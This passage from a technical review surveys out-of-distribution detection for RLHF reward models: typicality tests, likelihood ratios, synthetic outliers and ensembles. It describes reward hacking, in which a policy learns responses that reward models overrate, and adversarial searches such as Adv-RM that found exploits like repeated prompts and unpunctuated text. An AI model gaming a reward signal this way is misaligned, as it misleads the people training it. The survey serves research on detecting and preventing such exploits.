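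The sequences that the coin usually produces form its typical set. Their log-likelihoods are close to the average, which is −32.5 here. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this idea into a test. For a batch of M inputs, they compute

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. The test flags the batch if ε̂ is too large, so a suspiciously high likelihood counts against an input as much as a low one. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches from held-out normal data, so they need no outliers.

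The test works much better on batches than on single inputs. Suppose someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 95% of the time. Under the original model, the new sequences have an average log-likelihood of about −21.5, which is 11 above normal. A single normal sequence's log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 6.6, so one sequence from the new coin is hard to distinguish from a normal sequence that happens to have more heads than usual. Averaging ten sequences reduces the standard deviation to 2.1, which makes the difference of 11 obvious.

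The image results follow the same pattern. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. That could be enough to detect an overall drift in a policy's responses, but a reward model scores responses one at a time.

Larger batches don't always solve the problem, because the test uses only the average log-likelihood. A sequence of 90 heads followed by 10 tails has exactly the typical log-likelihood, so the test accepts batches of such sequences at any size. Real images can cause the same problem. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch.

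Typicality may not fully explain the failures either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) examines whether they come from typicality or from models that estimate densities badly away from their training data. It notes that some energy-based models do give these outliers lower likelihoods, even though their density estimates for such inputs can be inaccurate.

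### Filling in p_out without outliers

Other methods replace the uniform p_out with something more realistic. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use an ordinary lossless file compressor for this. They found that image models give higher likelihoods to simpler images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9. In one experiment, they blurred random noise into larger and larger blocks of color, and the likelihood rose at each step.

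If a compressor stores an image in L(x) bits, it implicitly gives that image a probability of 2^(−L(x)). Using this as p_out gives the OOD score

S(x) = −log₂ p_in(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits for a simple image that the compressor stores in 2.0, and 3.5 bits for a complicated one that the compressor stores in 4.5. The likelihood makes the simple image look more familiar. Its score, though, is 0.4, while the complicated image scores −1.0, so the simple image now looks more like an outlier. This happens because the model trained on normal data should beat a general-purpose compressor on normal data, but has no such advantage elsewhere.

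Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead train a second model on damaged copies of the normal data. They replace a random 10–20% of the pixels or letters, which destroys meaningful patterns but keeps general statistics such as how much of an image is black. The detector uses the log ratio of the two models' likelihoods, and for models that predict one element at a time this is a sum:

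LLR(x) = Σ_d log [p_in(x_d | x_<d) / p_back(x_d | x_<d)]

Here p_back is the second, "background" model, x_d is the d-th element, and x_<d is everything before it. A low value suggests an outlier. In text, a common word such as "the" might have a probability of 0.30 under the first model and 0.29 under the background model, adding only 0.03 to the sum. A word characteristic of the normal data might have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01, adding 2.1. Common words therefore have little effect on the sum, provided that both models predict them equally well.

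Both corrections reverse the result on house numbers. The table gives AUROC with the likelihood alone and after the correction.

| Normal data and outliers | p_out | Likelihood | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers (Glow) | Compressor | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (Glow) | Compressor | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (PixelCNN++) | Compressor | 52.6% | 53.5% |
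| CIFAR-10 and house numbers (PixelCNN++) | Background model | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits (PixelCNN++) | Background model | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| Known and newly discovered bacteria (LSTM) | Background model | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The gains are much smaller when the outliers resemble the normal data. Even the 73.6% on CIFAR-100 is somewhat inflated, because Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with the training images. The same score had an AUROC of 61.8%, rather than the ideal 50%, on held-out CIFAR-10 images, which are not outliers.

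The bacteria test is the closest of these to text. Ren and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the next letter in 250-letter DNA fragments, using ten known classes of bacteria as normal data. They tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new. The ratio removed most of this dependence. It scored 75.5%, which was modest but the best result of any method they tried. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 69.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance fell from 94.2% on the clothing images to 52.5% here. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because the new bacteria are scattered among the known ones in the family tree, whereas digits and clothes are quite distinct.

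The background model needs no outliers for training, but Ren and colleagues used some to choose how much to corrupt its training data. For the DNA test, they used outliers from another 60 classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016. They write that simulated outliers can also be used for this tuning.

How the developer estimates the ratio also matters. In principle, a classifier trained to separate normal inputs from damaged ones learns the same ratio as the two generative models. But on clothing and digits, its AUROC was only 45.5%. The classifier may have learned to recognize the damage, which real outliers don't have.

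Many other choices of p_out are possible. Outlier Exposure uses real auxiliary examples, and for text a general pretrained language model is an obvious candidate. No choice is best for all outliers. With house numbers as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, plain likelihood has an AUROC of nearly 100%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Resultant* that several methods designed to fix the original failure do worse than likelihood on this reversed pair. They also consider the cause of the original failure unresolved.

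### What the impossibility results rule out

A better model of p_in would not remove the need for an assumption. Le Lan and Dinh show that likelihoods can mislead even when the density model is perfect, because a density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the input. If z is a reversible function of x, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so the second point looks more unusual. Now record the data as z = x². Since dz/dx = 2x, the density of z is 1 everywhere, and neither point looks unusual, even though the data are the same.

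Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any densities, so it can give normal inputs lower densities than outliers. The typicality test has the same weakness. The ratio p_in/p_out stays the same because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

This proof doesn't apply directly to text, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. A language model gives each token sequence a probability rather than a density, and renaming the sequences doesn't change their probabilities. But a similar problem arises because the same meaning can be written as many different strings. Suppose 60% of normal responses to a prompt are explanations, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, and 1% are one fixed apology. Each explanation has a probability of 0.06%, so the apology is about 17 times as likely as any one of them. Changing the tokenizer (the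 program that splits text into tokens) or the language can also change which responses count as different.

A more basic objection, which applies to both text and images, is that for any detector, some source of outliers could produce only responses that the detector accepts. Le Lan and Dinh cite a formal result of this kind, that no test beats chance against a completely unspecified outlier distribution. Real outliers may not all fall within the accepted set, but training a policy against a detector would push the policy toward responses in that set.

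In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when an algorithm can learn to detect outliers in the "probably approximately correct" sense, which roughly means that with enough training data, it very probably comes close to the best detector available. They find a condition that every learnable case must meet and prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios, but note that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice.

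*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the amount of data needed vary from one problem to another. These theorems therefore don't rule out a useful detector of over-optimized responses, though they do undermine any promise to catch every possible outlier.

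### Likelihood in a different representation

If likelihoods depend on how the input is represented, a better representation might make them more useful for detecting outliers. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested this on images in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, using diffusion models, a more recent type of generative model, to estimate likelihoods. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. One trained on the features that a CIFAR-10 classifier computes from each image correctly gave the house numbers lower likelihoods.

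They then used ImageNet photographs as normal data and four other image collections as outliers, and computed the features with encoders pretrained without labels. The results depended heavily on the encoder. Average AUROC was 93.2% with DINOv2, 87.2% with the older DINO, and 63.8% with MAE. The detection method mattered much less. With DINOv2, nearest-neighbor distance reached 93.1%, almost the same as likelihood.

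The diffusion model was trained without outliers, but it used features that DINOv2 had learned from 142 million images. The encoder also has to suit the task. When Ding and colleagues took healthy tissue as normal data and tumors as outliers, likelihood had an AUROC of 89.4% with an encoder pretrained on tissue images and 61.3% with DINO, which had learned from ordinary photographs. Choosing an encoder for a method like this means assuming that outliers will differ from normal data in its features, since the detector can't catch other differences.

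## Why are standard detectors hard to apply to reward models for text?

Dai and colleagues also write that current detectors "are not applicable to reward prediction", but they don't explain this in detail. Standard detectors are hard to apply to reward models, especially those that use only a model's outputs.

### One score and no classes

Maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the energy score all use a classifier's logits, one for each class. A reward model outputs a single number, R. The softmax of a single number is e^R / e^R = 1, so every response gets a maximum softmax probability of 100% at any temperature. The energy is −log e^R = −R, the reward with its sign reversed. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch for language models that generate text, since many detectors assume a classifier and these models don't have one.

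Detectors that treat a high softmax probability as a sign of familiarity need classes, and two responses to the same prompt can serve as the classes. If their rewards are R_0 and R_1, the larger softmax probability is σ(|R_0 − R_1|). But this depends only on the difference in reward, which has little to do with familiarity. Two good answers of a familiar kind, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.9, get a probability of about 0.52 and look unfamiliar, while a good answer at 2.0 paired with gibberish at −4.0 gets 0.998 and looks very familiar.

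### An arbitrary level for each prompt

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, used the energy of the pair instead:

S = −log(e^(R_0) + e^(R_1))

This score depends on how high the two rewards are as well as on the gap between them, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap. Adding a constant to both rewards therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this constant, c(x), can be different for every prompt. The energy score, however, shifts by c(x):

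−log(e^(R_0 + c(x)) + e^(R_1 + c(x))) = S − c(x)

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 and 0.5 to two responses to a familiar prompt, and 1.0 and −1.0 to two responses to an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar pair has the higher energy score (−1.1 versus −2.2), so it correctly looks more like an outlier. A second reward model gives the same rewards on the familiar prompt but adds 3 to every reward on the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar pair's score drops to −4.1, so it wrongly looks more familiar than the other pair. Yet both models predict the same probability for every comparison between responses to the same prompt, so preference data can't favor one model over the other.

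Statisticians usually solve this problem by adding a constraint, such as requiring all the scores to sum to zero (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). One constraint is enough for ranking chess players if the games connect them all. A reward model would need one for every prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as many Bradley-Terry models, one per prompt, merged into a single network, and adds a penalty that pushes the rewards in each training batch toward a sum of zero. The penalty discourages extreme rewards, but a batch can still sum to zero when the rewards are 3 too high on one prompt and 3 too low on another.

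In practice, the level isn't random, because the same network scores every prompt. It may carry some information about how familiar the input is, but the loss doesn't ensure that it does.

Subtracting the pair's average reward would remove c(x), but the energy score would then rank pairs in the same order as maximum softmax probability. With d = R_0 − R_1, the score becomes −log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)), and both scores depend only on the size of the gap between the two rewards. Any advantage of the energy score over maximum softmax probability must therefore come from the average reward, which can differ arbitrarily from prompt to prompt.

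### Testing the energy score

LeVine and colleagues tested the score on a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on a language model called DeBERTa. Their in-distribution data was a dataset of English texts with pairs of summaries, which was part of the reward model's training data. To create outliers, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table averages results across the three languages. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, so chance is 50%.

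| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection AUROC | Detection FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% | 63.11% | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% | 72.84% | 71.46% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% | 77.12% | 60.21% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy by about 7 points, while translating the prompts reduced it by 2. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which mainly changes the responses.

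Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions, about 80 should be right. Here, confidence is σ(|R_0 − R_1|). LeVine and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Translating only the prompts slightly improved calibration, but translating the responses made it clearly worse.

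To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on normal text. Its confidence was therefore most misleading on responses that were only somewhat unusual. The results for translated text resembled those for a 15% chance of changing each word. They don't claim that scrambled words represent any real shift, and they note that the original preference labels may no longer apply to heavily scrambled text.

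Accuracy and confidence dropped less than LeVine and colleagues expected, even when the prompts were completely random. This suggests that this reward model's scores for summaries depended little on the text being summarized.

The energy score detected outliers better than chance, but not well. LeVine and colleagues don't state which class counts as positive for FPR@95, but error rates of 60% to 72% are high either way. Detection improved as they scrambled more words, and energy beat maximum softmax probability. So on these outliers the average reward carried some information about whether an input was familiar, even though the loss doesn't require it to.

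### Newer reward models under shift

Reward models newer than the OpenAssistant model also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same general aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The training labels came from a smaller, weaker reward model. To measure how much these labels reduced accuracy, they compared the results with those of equally large models trained on the datasets' original labels.

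With the simplest training method, the average gap was 1.01 percentage points on held-out data from the training dataset and 6.37 points on the other datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.37 points to the weaker labels. The remaining 5.2 points come from the change of dataset and would persist even with the original labels. Some of this loss may not be due to unfamiliar text, because annotators also judged responses differently across the datasets.

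A reward model's robustness also depends on the type of shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models that have a separate scoring layer with ones that compute the reward from a language model's own token probabilities. The models without a scoring layer were less robust to changes in individual tokens but did as well or better when the domain changed. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase made it more robust to other changes not seen in training.

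### Why over-optimized responses may look familiar

The energy score could detect many of LeVine and colleagues' outliers because they tended to receive lower rewards, and a low average reward gives a high OOD score. By contrast, over-optimized responses have high rewards, which is why the policy produces them, and many of those rewards are overestimates.

For example, suppose typical responses early in training get rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, for an energy score of −2.2. If later responses get 6.0 and 5.0, the score falls to −6.3, and the detector rates them as more in-distribution than the early ones. During reinforcement learning, a reward model often scores responses one at a time, and the energy score of a single response is −R. Training the policy to raise R therefore also trains it to produce responses that the detector rates as in-distribution.

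This failure is an inference from the formula, since LeVine and colleagues didn't test the score on responses from an optimized policy. There is evidence for the premise, though. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models can give high scores to low-quality responses unlike their training data.

A very high reward can be a mistake, but an excellent response should also get one, so a detector needs independent checks to tell mistaken rewards from deserved ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from such checks.

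### Outliers that change as the policy trains

In most tests of image detectors, the outliers are a fixed dataset, such as photographs of house numbers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the outliers, and they change as it trains. A detector tuned on outliers from one stage of training may therefore miss those from the next. Checking whether it does requires new judgments of quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that over-optimization is hard to detect during training without labeled examples from the regions the policy is exploring.

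Collecting more preference data from the original policy doesn't fully solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model generally can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so fitting some responses better means fitting others worse. With unlimited comparisons of the original policy's responses, training finds the best compromise for those responses, which generally isn't the best one for a later policy's responses. In a small simulation, with points on a plane in place of text, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, while true reward rose at first and then declined.

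Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If π_1 is the original policy and π_i the current one, the weight of a comparison is

w = [π_i(y_w | x) π_i(y_l | x)] / [π_1(y_w | x) π_1(y_l | x)]

This needs no outlier data or new labels, because the developer can compute how likely each policy is to generate each response. But the preference data must come from a known model.

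On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model scored the method's summaries higher than the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard reinforcement learning. The weights explain only part of this gain, because the method also updates the reference model in the KL penalty at each stage. In a separate single-run comparison, this update alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

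Another approach is to keep adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that this gives better supervision during training. Both approaches try to make the reward model accurate on new responses. This reduces the need to detect such responses, but neither approach identifies which ones the reward model still scores unreliably.

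### No natural set of outliers

Outlier Exposure worked well for film reviews partly because almost anything that wasn't a film review could serve as an outlier. Preference data for a general assistant may include encyclopedic answers, code, poems and apologies, so training a detector to reject Wikipedia sentences could also make it reject good factual answers. Random text wouldn't help much either, because over-optimized responses are often fluent.

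Whether a response is unusual also depends on the prompt. A recipe is an ordinary response to a question about dinner but a strange one to a question about tax law, so a useful set of outliers would need to contain prompt–response pairs. Hofmann and colleagues note more generally that training outliers rarely represent all the inputs a model will receive in use, and that a large, varied set isn't always available, for example in translation from a less widely spoken language.

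### Access, and what still transfers

LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score partly because it needs only the reward model's outputs. Other detectors need gradients, changes to training, internal features or the original training data, and the owner of a reward model may not share these or allow such changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, detects reward hacking from distances between internal features, which an outside user may not be able to see. Developers who train their own reward model, as Dai and colleagues did, have access to all of this.

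Standard detectors can still be applied to reward models. LeVine and colleagues applied one in 2023, and it beat chance. Reward models have no classes and their reward level is arbitrary, which causes problems for scores computed from rewards, but a detector can use internal features or the probability of the text instead.

Outlier detection can also work on text. Hofmann and colleagues built a detector from the internal features of a summarization model trained on BBC news articles, without using any outliers. When set to accept 95% of normal articles, it accepted an average of 4.67% of outliers from four other sources, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are also news, it accepted 12.88%, compared with 74.2%. English-to-French translation was much harder, and the same detector accepted 70.37% of outliers, compared with the previous best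 of 77.08%.

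## Can the missing outliers be generated or collected?

A developer who has no outliers for a reward model can try to generate or collect some. A language model can write the kinds of text that the reward model handles badly, or a search procedure can look for responses that the reward model overrates. The developer can also wait until the policy produces unusual responses and pay for judgments of them. All three methods supply the "additional information" that Dai and colleagues want to do without, so their usefulness depends on how much money or compute they require and whether the resulting outliers resemble over-optimized responses.

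### Asking a language model for outliers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) generated outliers with Llama 3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. For outliers from the same domain as the normal data, they used one prompt. For example, they showed the model some public comments from news websites, each labeled positive or negative, and asked for five film reviews with matching labels. For outliers from a different domain, they used two prompts. They first asked for ten varied math questions, then showed the model some questions of this kind and asked for new ones with step-by-step answers. Finally, they removed invalid, repetitive, very long and very short texts.

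They train detectors on normal data and these synthetic outliers in two ways. One way is to freeze an existing model and fit a single extra layer, which turns the model's internal features φ(x) into a probability:

P(outlier | x) = σ(wᵀφ(x))

Training changes only the weights w, so the model's original outputs stay the same. The other way is to fine-tune a classifier with an extra class for outliers.

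They used the second way on eight pairs of datasets. The normal data were either reader comments from news sites or prompts and responses about unethical but non-violent behavior. The table gives the share of outliers that each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal texts. The detector in the last column was trained on real examples from the same dataset as the test outliers.

| Normal data | Outliers | Energy score | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
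|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader comments | Math problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reader comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reader comments | Film reviews | 70.4% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Reader comments | Statements about minorities | 84.9% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical behavior | Math problems | 47.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Unethical behavior | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
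| Unethical behavior | Sex, drugs and weapons | 92.5% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical behavior | Discrimination and hate speech | 92.9% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Four of the detectors tested, including the energy score, used no outlier training, and on every pair even the best of the four accepted at least 24% of the outliers. Synthetic outliers worked as well as real ones for math and programming problems. They worked less well when the outliers resembled the normal data, and in the last two rows the detector accepted more than half of the outliers.

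These results provide little evidence about outliers that nobody foresaw, because the prompts describe the test outliers. The prompt for math problems asks for a person, a problem and numbers, and it requires the final answer to follow the marker "####", as in the test dataset. Abbas and colleagues therefore had to know what the outliers would look like, even though they didn't have to collect them. In one experiment, a detector trained on synthetic math problems and statements about minorities accepted none of the programming problems, a type of outlier that was missing from training. That is encouraging, though programming problems are also very different from reader comments.

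Generating the text takes little compute, and a smaller generator is often good enough. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the detector still accepted no math problems, but the share of film reviews it accepted rose from 10.2% to 13.6%.

For reward modeling, Abbas and colleagues froze Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and added a single layer that labels each input "in" or "out", so that a developer can ignore the scores of inputs labeled "out". They took the two classes from RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. They treated chat as in-distribution because Starling gets 98% of chat comparisons right, and reasoning (math and code) as out-of-distribution because it gets only 58% right there. After training on synthetic outliers, the added layer labeled 94.8% of test inputs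 correctly, compared with 95.2% after training on real reasoning examples.

This is a narrow counterexample to the statement that current detectors don't apply to reward prediction. "In-distribution" here means a category in which the reward model is accurate, whatever its training data contained. The outliers are a whole category of tasks, and a program is easy to tell apart from a chat answer. An over-optimized response answers the same kind of prompt as before and may differ only in being longer or more apologetic, so the last two rows of the table are probably a better guide to how well a detector would identify one. Abbas and colleagues leave detecting over-optimization to future work.

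A developer could ask the generator for long, apologetic answers, but only after noticing that the policy produces them. If the developer then penalized such answers, further training could lead the policy to some other flaw that the synthetic outliers don't include.

Discarding the inputs labeled "out" may not remove the most errors either. In the test with sex, drugs and weapons as outliers, Abbas and colleagues discarded the 20% of inputs that each method ranked as most suspicious. Their detector removed 44% of the outliers, and maximum softmax probability removed 27%. Yet maximum softmax probability led to slightly fewer errors overall, because it also removed many normal inputs on which the classifier had low confidence.

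### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues don't describe the outliers in advance. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Call the target reward model R_A and the other one R_B, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The language model that does the searching receives this reward:

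r(x, y) = R_A(x, y) − λR_B(x, y) if R_A(x, y) > T(x), and R_A(x, y) − C otherwise

Here T(x) is the average R_A for the initial policy's responses to the prompt, and the constant C ensures that the second case always gives a lower reward than the first. The weight λ is between 8 and 12.

The large weight matters because two reward models can both score a response highly but give it different scores. Suppose R_A and R_B give one response 3 and 1, and another 1 and −1. The gap is 2 in both cases. With λ = 10, the objective is −7 for the first response and 11 for the second, so the search favors the one that R_B scores as bad.

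Bukharin and colleagues first tested the search with a gold reward model in place of human judgment. Under their stricter criterion, an attack succeeds if the response scores above average on R_A but at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. The search met this criterion on all 128 test prompts, while an ordinary over-optimized policy met it on 1.3%. Giving R_A and R_B equal weight cut the success rate on training prompts from 93% to 16%.

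They then attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators agreed that the model had ranked the pair wrongly in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The smallest model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the middle one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to responses without punctuation. Nobody had to think of these flaws beforehand, which is the main advantage of this method over synthetic outliers.

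Adv-RM retrains the reward model on the responses it finds rather than using them to build a detector. It keeps a response if R_A scores it above T(x) and the weighted disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. In each new training pair, the rejected response is one of these, and the preferred response is an above-average one from the initial policy. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

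No annotator checks the new pairs, which saves money but lets in mistakes. If the 79% success rate against the largest reward model is typical, about a fifth of the pairs would have wrong or doubtful labels.

The retrained reward models made policy training more stable. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with standard reward models, as measured by language-model judges. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score fell less afterward. Accuracy on RewardBench, the usual benchmark, barely reflected the improvement in stability (84.0% versus 83.3%).

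Adv-RM needs no new human labels, but it triples the computation. Standard training of the reward model and policy took 224 GPU hours, and the two extra rounds brought the total to 672. RRM, a method that needs less computation, compares each response with random responses to other prompts, which serve as bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM quite a strong competitor, although training was much more stable with Adv-RM.

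The search misses any response that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The responses it finds also aren't very varied, which may be why adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse. The search found gibberish and missing punctuation, whereas the over-optimized policy in these experiments often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Training the reward model on the extreme cases still made policy training more stable, but that doesn't show that the reward model now handles the subtle ones.

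A failed search also doesn't prove that the reward model has no weaknesses left. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that in RLHF the policy itself acts as an attacker, and it isn't limited to the attacks used in adversarial training. They found that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others. For instance, training against word substitutions gives little protection against inserted sentences that are unrelated to the text. Reward models can also seem more robust than they are if the attack stops too early, so they allowed up to 512 rounds of edits. Combining several kinds of adversarial training gave better protection and reduced reward hacking. They note that Bukharin and colleagues didn't test Adv-RM against standard attacks.

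The results of a search can also be used to train a detector. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a language model called the Hacker learns to exploit the reward model, and an Auditor learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal features. During policy training, the reward for a response is reduced when the Auditor rates it as probably an exploit. These exploits are much closer to the outliers that matter than math problems are, but the Auditor's training data still lacks any exploits that the Hacker didn't find.

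### Asking for labels during training

The policy is the best source of over-optimized responses because it produces the ones that need checking. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, 2025) uses an energy-based OOD score during training to pick out examples that the reward model may be misjudging. An oracle, whose judgments the method treats as correct, gives feedback on these examples, and the feedback improves both the reward model and the policy.

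They report that the policy improved on the LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard tests for language models, and that the reward model improved on RewardBench. In another workshop version, Srivastava and colleagues instead report the policy's gain on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. These gains show that new feedback helps, but not necessarily that the energy score chose the right examples. Showing that would require a comparison with the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen examples.

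The cost of collecting outliers depends largely on which responses the developer chooses to have judged. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses, the reward model badly overrates 100 of them, and the developer can afford 500 judgments. Random selection would find about five of the overrated responses, and a perfect detector would find all 100. An energy score computed from the rewards treats highly rewarded responses as familiar, so using it as the detector could find fewer than five.

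Repeated labeling lets the reward model learn about new behavior as the policy changes. *PrefPI* (2026) uses it with policies that act in an environment rather than write text. In two of the methods it compares, the reward model gets new preference labels at every iteration, and one of these methods uses 50 labeled examples of behavior each time. The policy can still move beyond the labeled examples between updates, so frequent updates are safer but require more labeling.

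A language model can take over some of the annotators' work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a language model groups of responses from the training run, each marked as higher-scored or lower-scored. The model is instructed to look for serious flaws that appear only in the higher-scored responses and don't already carry a penalty. The list of penalties can grow as the policy finds new exploits, but the comparison can't reveal a flaw that has spread to every response in a group.

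Labeling on demand can cover outliers that nobody imagined, but only if something selects them for the oracle to label. When the labeling budget is limited, that selection requires a detector that works before anyone has labeled the new responses.

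## Can internal features or ensemble disagreement reveal unfamiliar responses?

Developers can look for unfamiliar responses before anyone has labeled them, either by training several reward models and checking where they disagree or by examining the activations inside a single model. Neither approach needs outlier data. Researchers were using ensembles of reward models to counter over-optimization in 2023, two years before Dai and colleagues wrote that current detectors don't apply to reward prediction.

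### Combining several reward models

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately, with different random seeds or different parts of the preference data. Training on the preference data pushes the models toward similar scores on familiar responses. They extrapolate differently on other responses, so a large disagreement suggests that a response is unfamiliar.

Thomas Coste and others proposed three ways to combine the scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). If R_1, …, R_K are the rewards from K models, with mean μ and variance σ², the combined reward is one of these:

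- the mean, μ
- the worst case, min_i R_i
- the uncertainty-weighted reward, μ − λσ²

The second and third rules are pessimistic, because they lower the reward when the models disagree. Here is an invented example with three models and λ = 0.5:

| Response | Three rewards | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary answer | 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.48 |
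| Gibberish that fools two models | 4.0, 3.0, −1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Padded answer that fools all three | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.98 |

The mean ranks the gibberish above the good answer, and both pessimistic rules correct this. But all three rules rank the padded answer first, because the models all give it similarly high scores. If annotators usually preferred longer answers, every model trained on their choices can learn to reward length, whatever its random seed.

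Models can also disagree on familiar responses, because the level of the rewards on each prompt is arbitrary. If one of two otherwise identical models gives rewards 3 points higher on some prompt, the variance of their rewards there is 4.5, even for ordinary responses. A developer could reduce the problem by subtracting each model's average reward on a few ordinary responses to the same prompt.

### Deriving the rules

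Coste and others treated λ as a setting to tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They replace the single reward with a distribution p(r | x, y) over possible rewards, which an ensemble approximates with a handful of samples. They then imagine an adversary who can swap p for a worse distribution Q, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

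R_τ = min_Q { E_Q[r] + τ KL(Q ‖ p) } = −τ log E_p[e^(−r/τ)]

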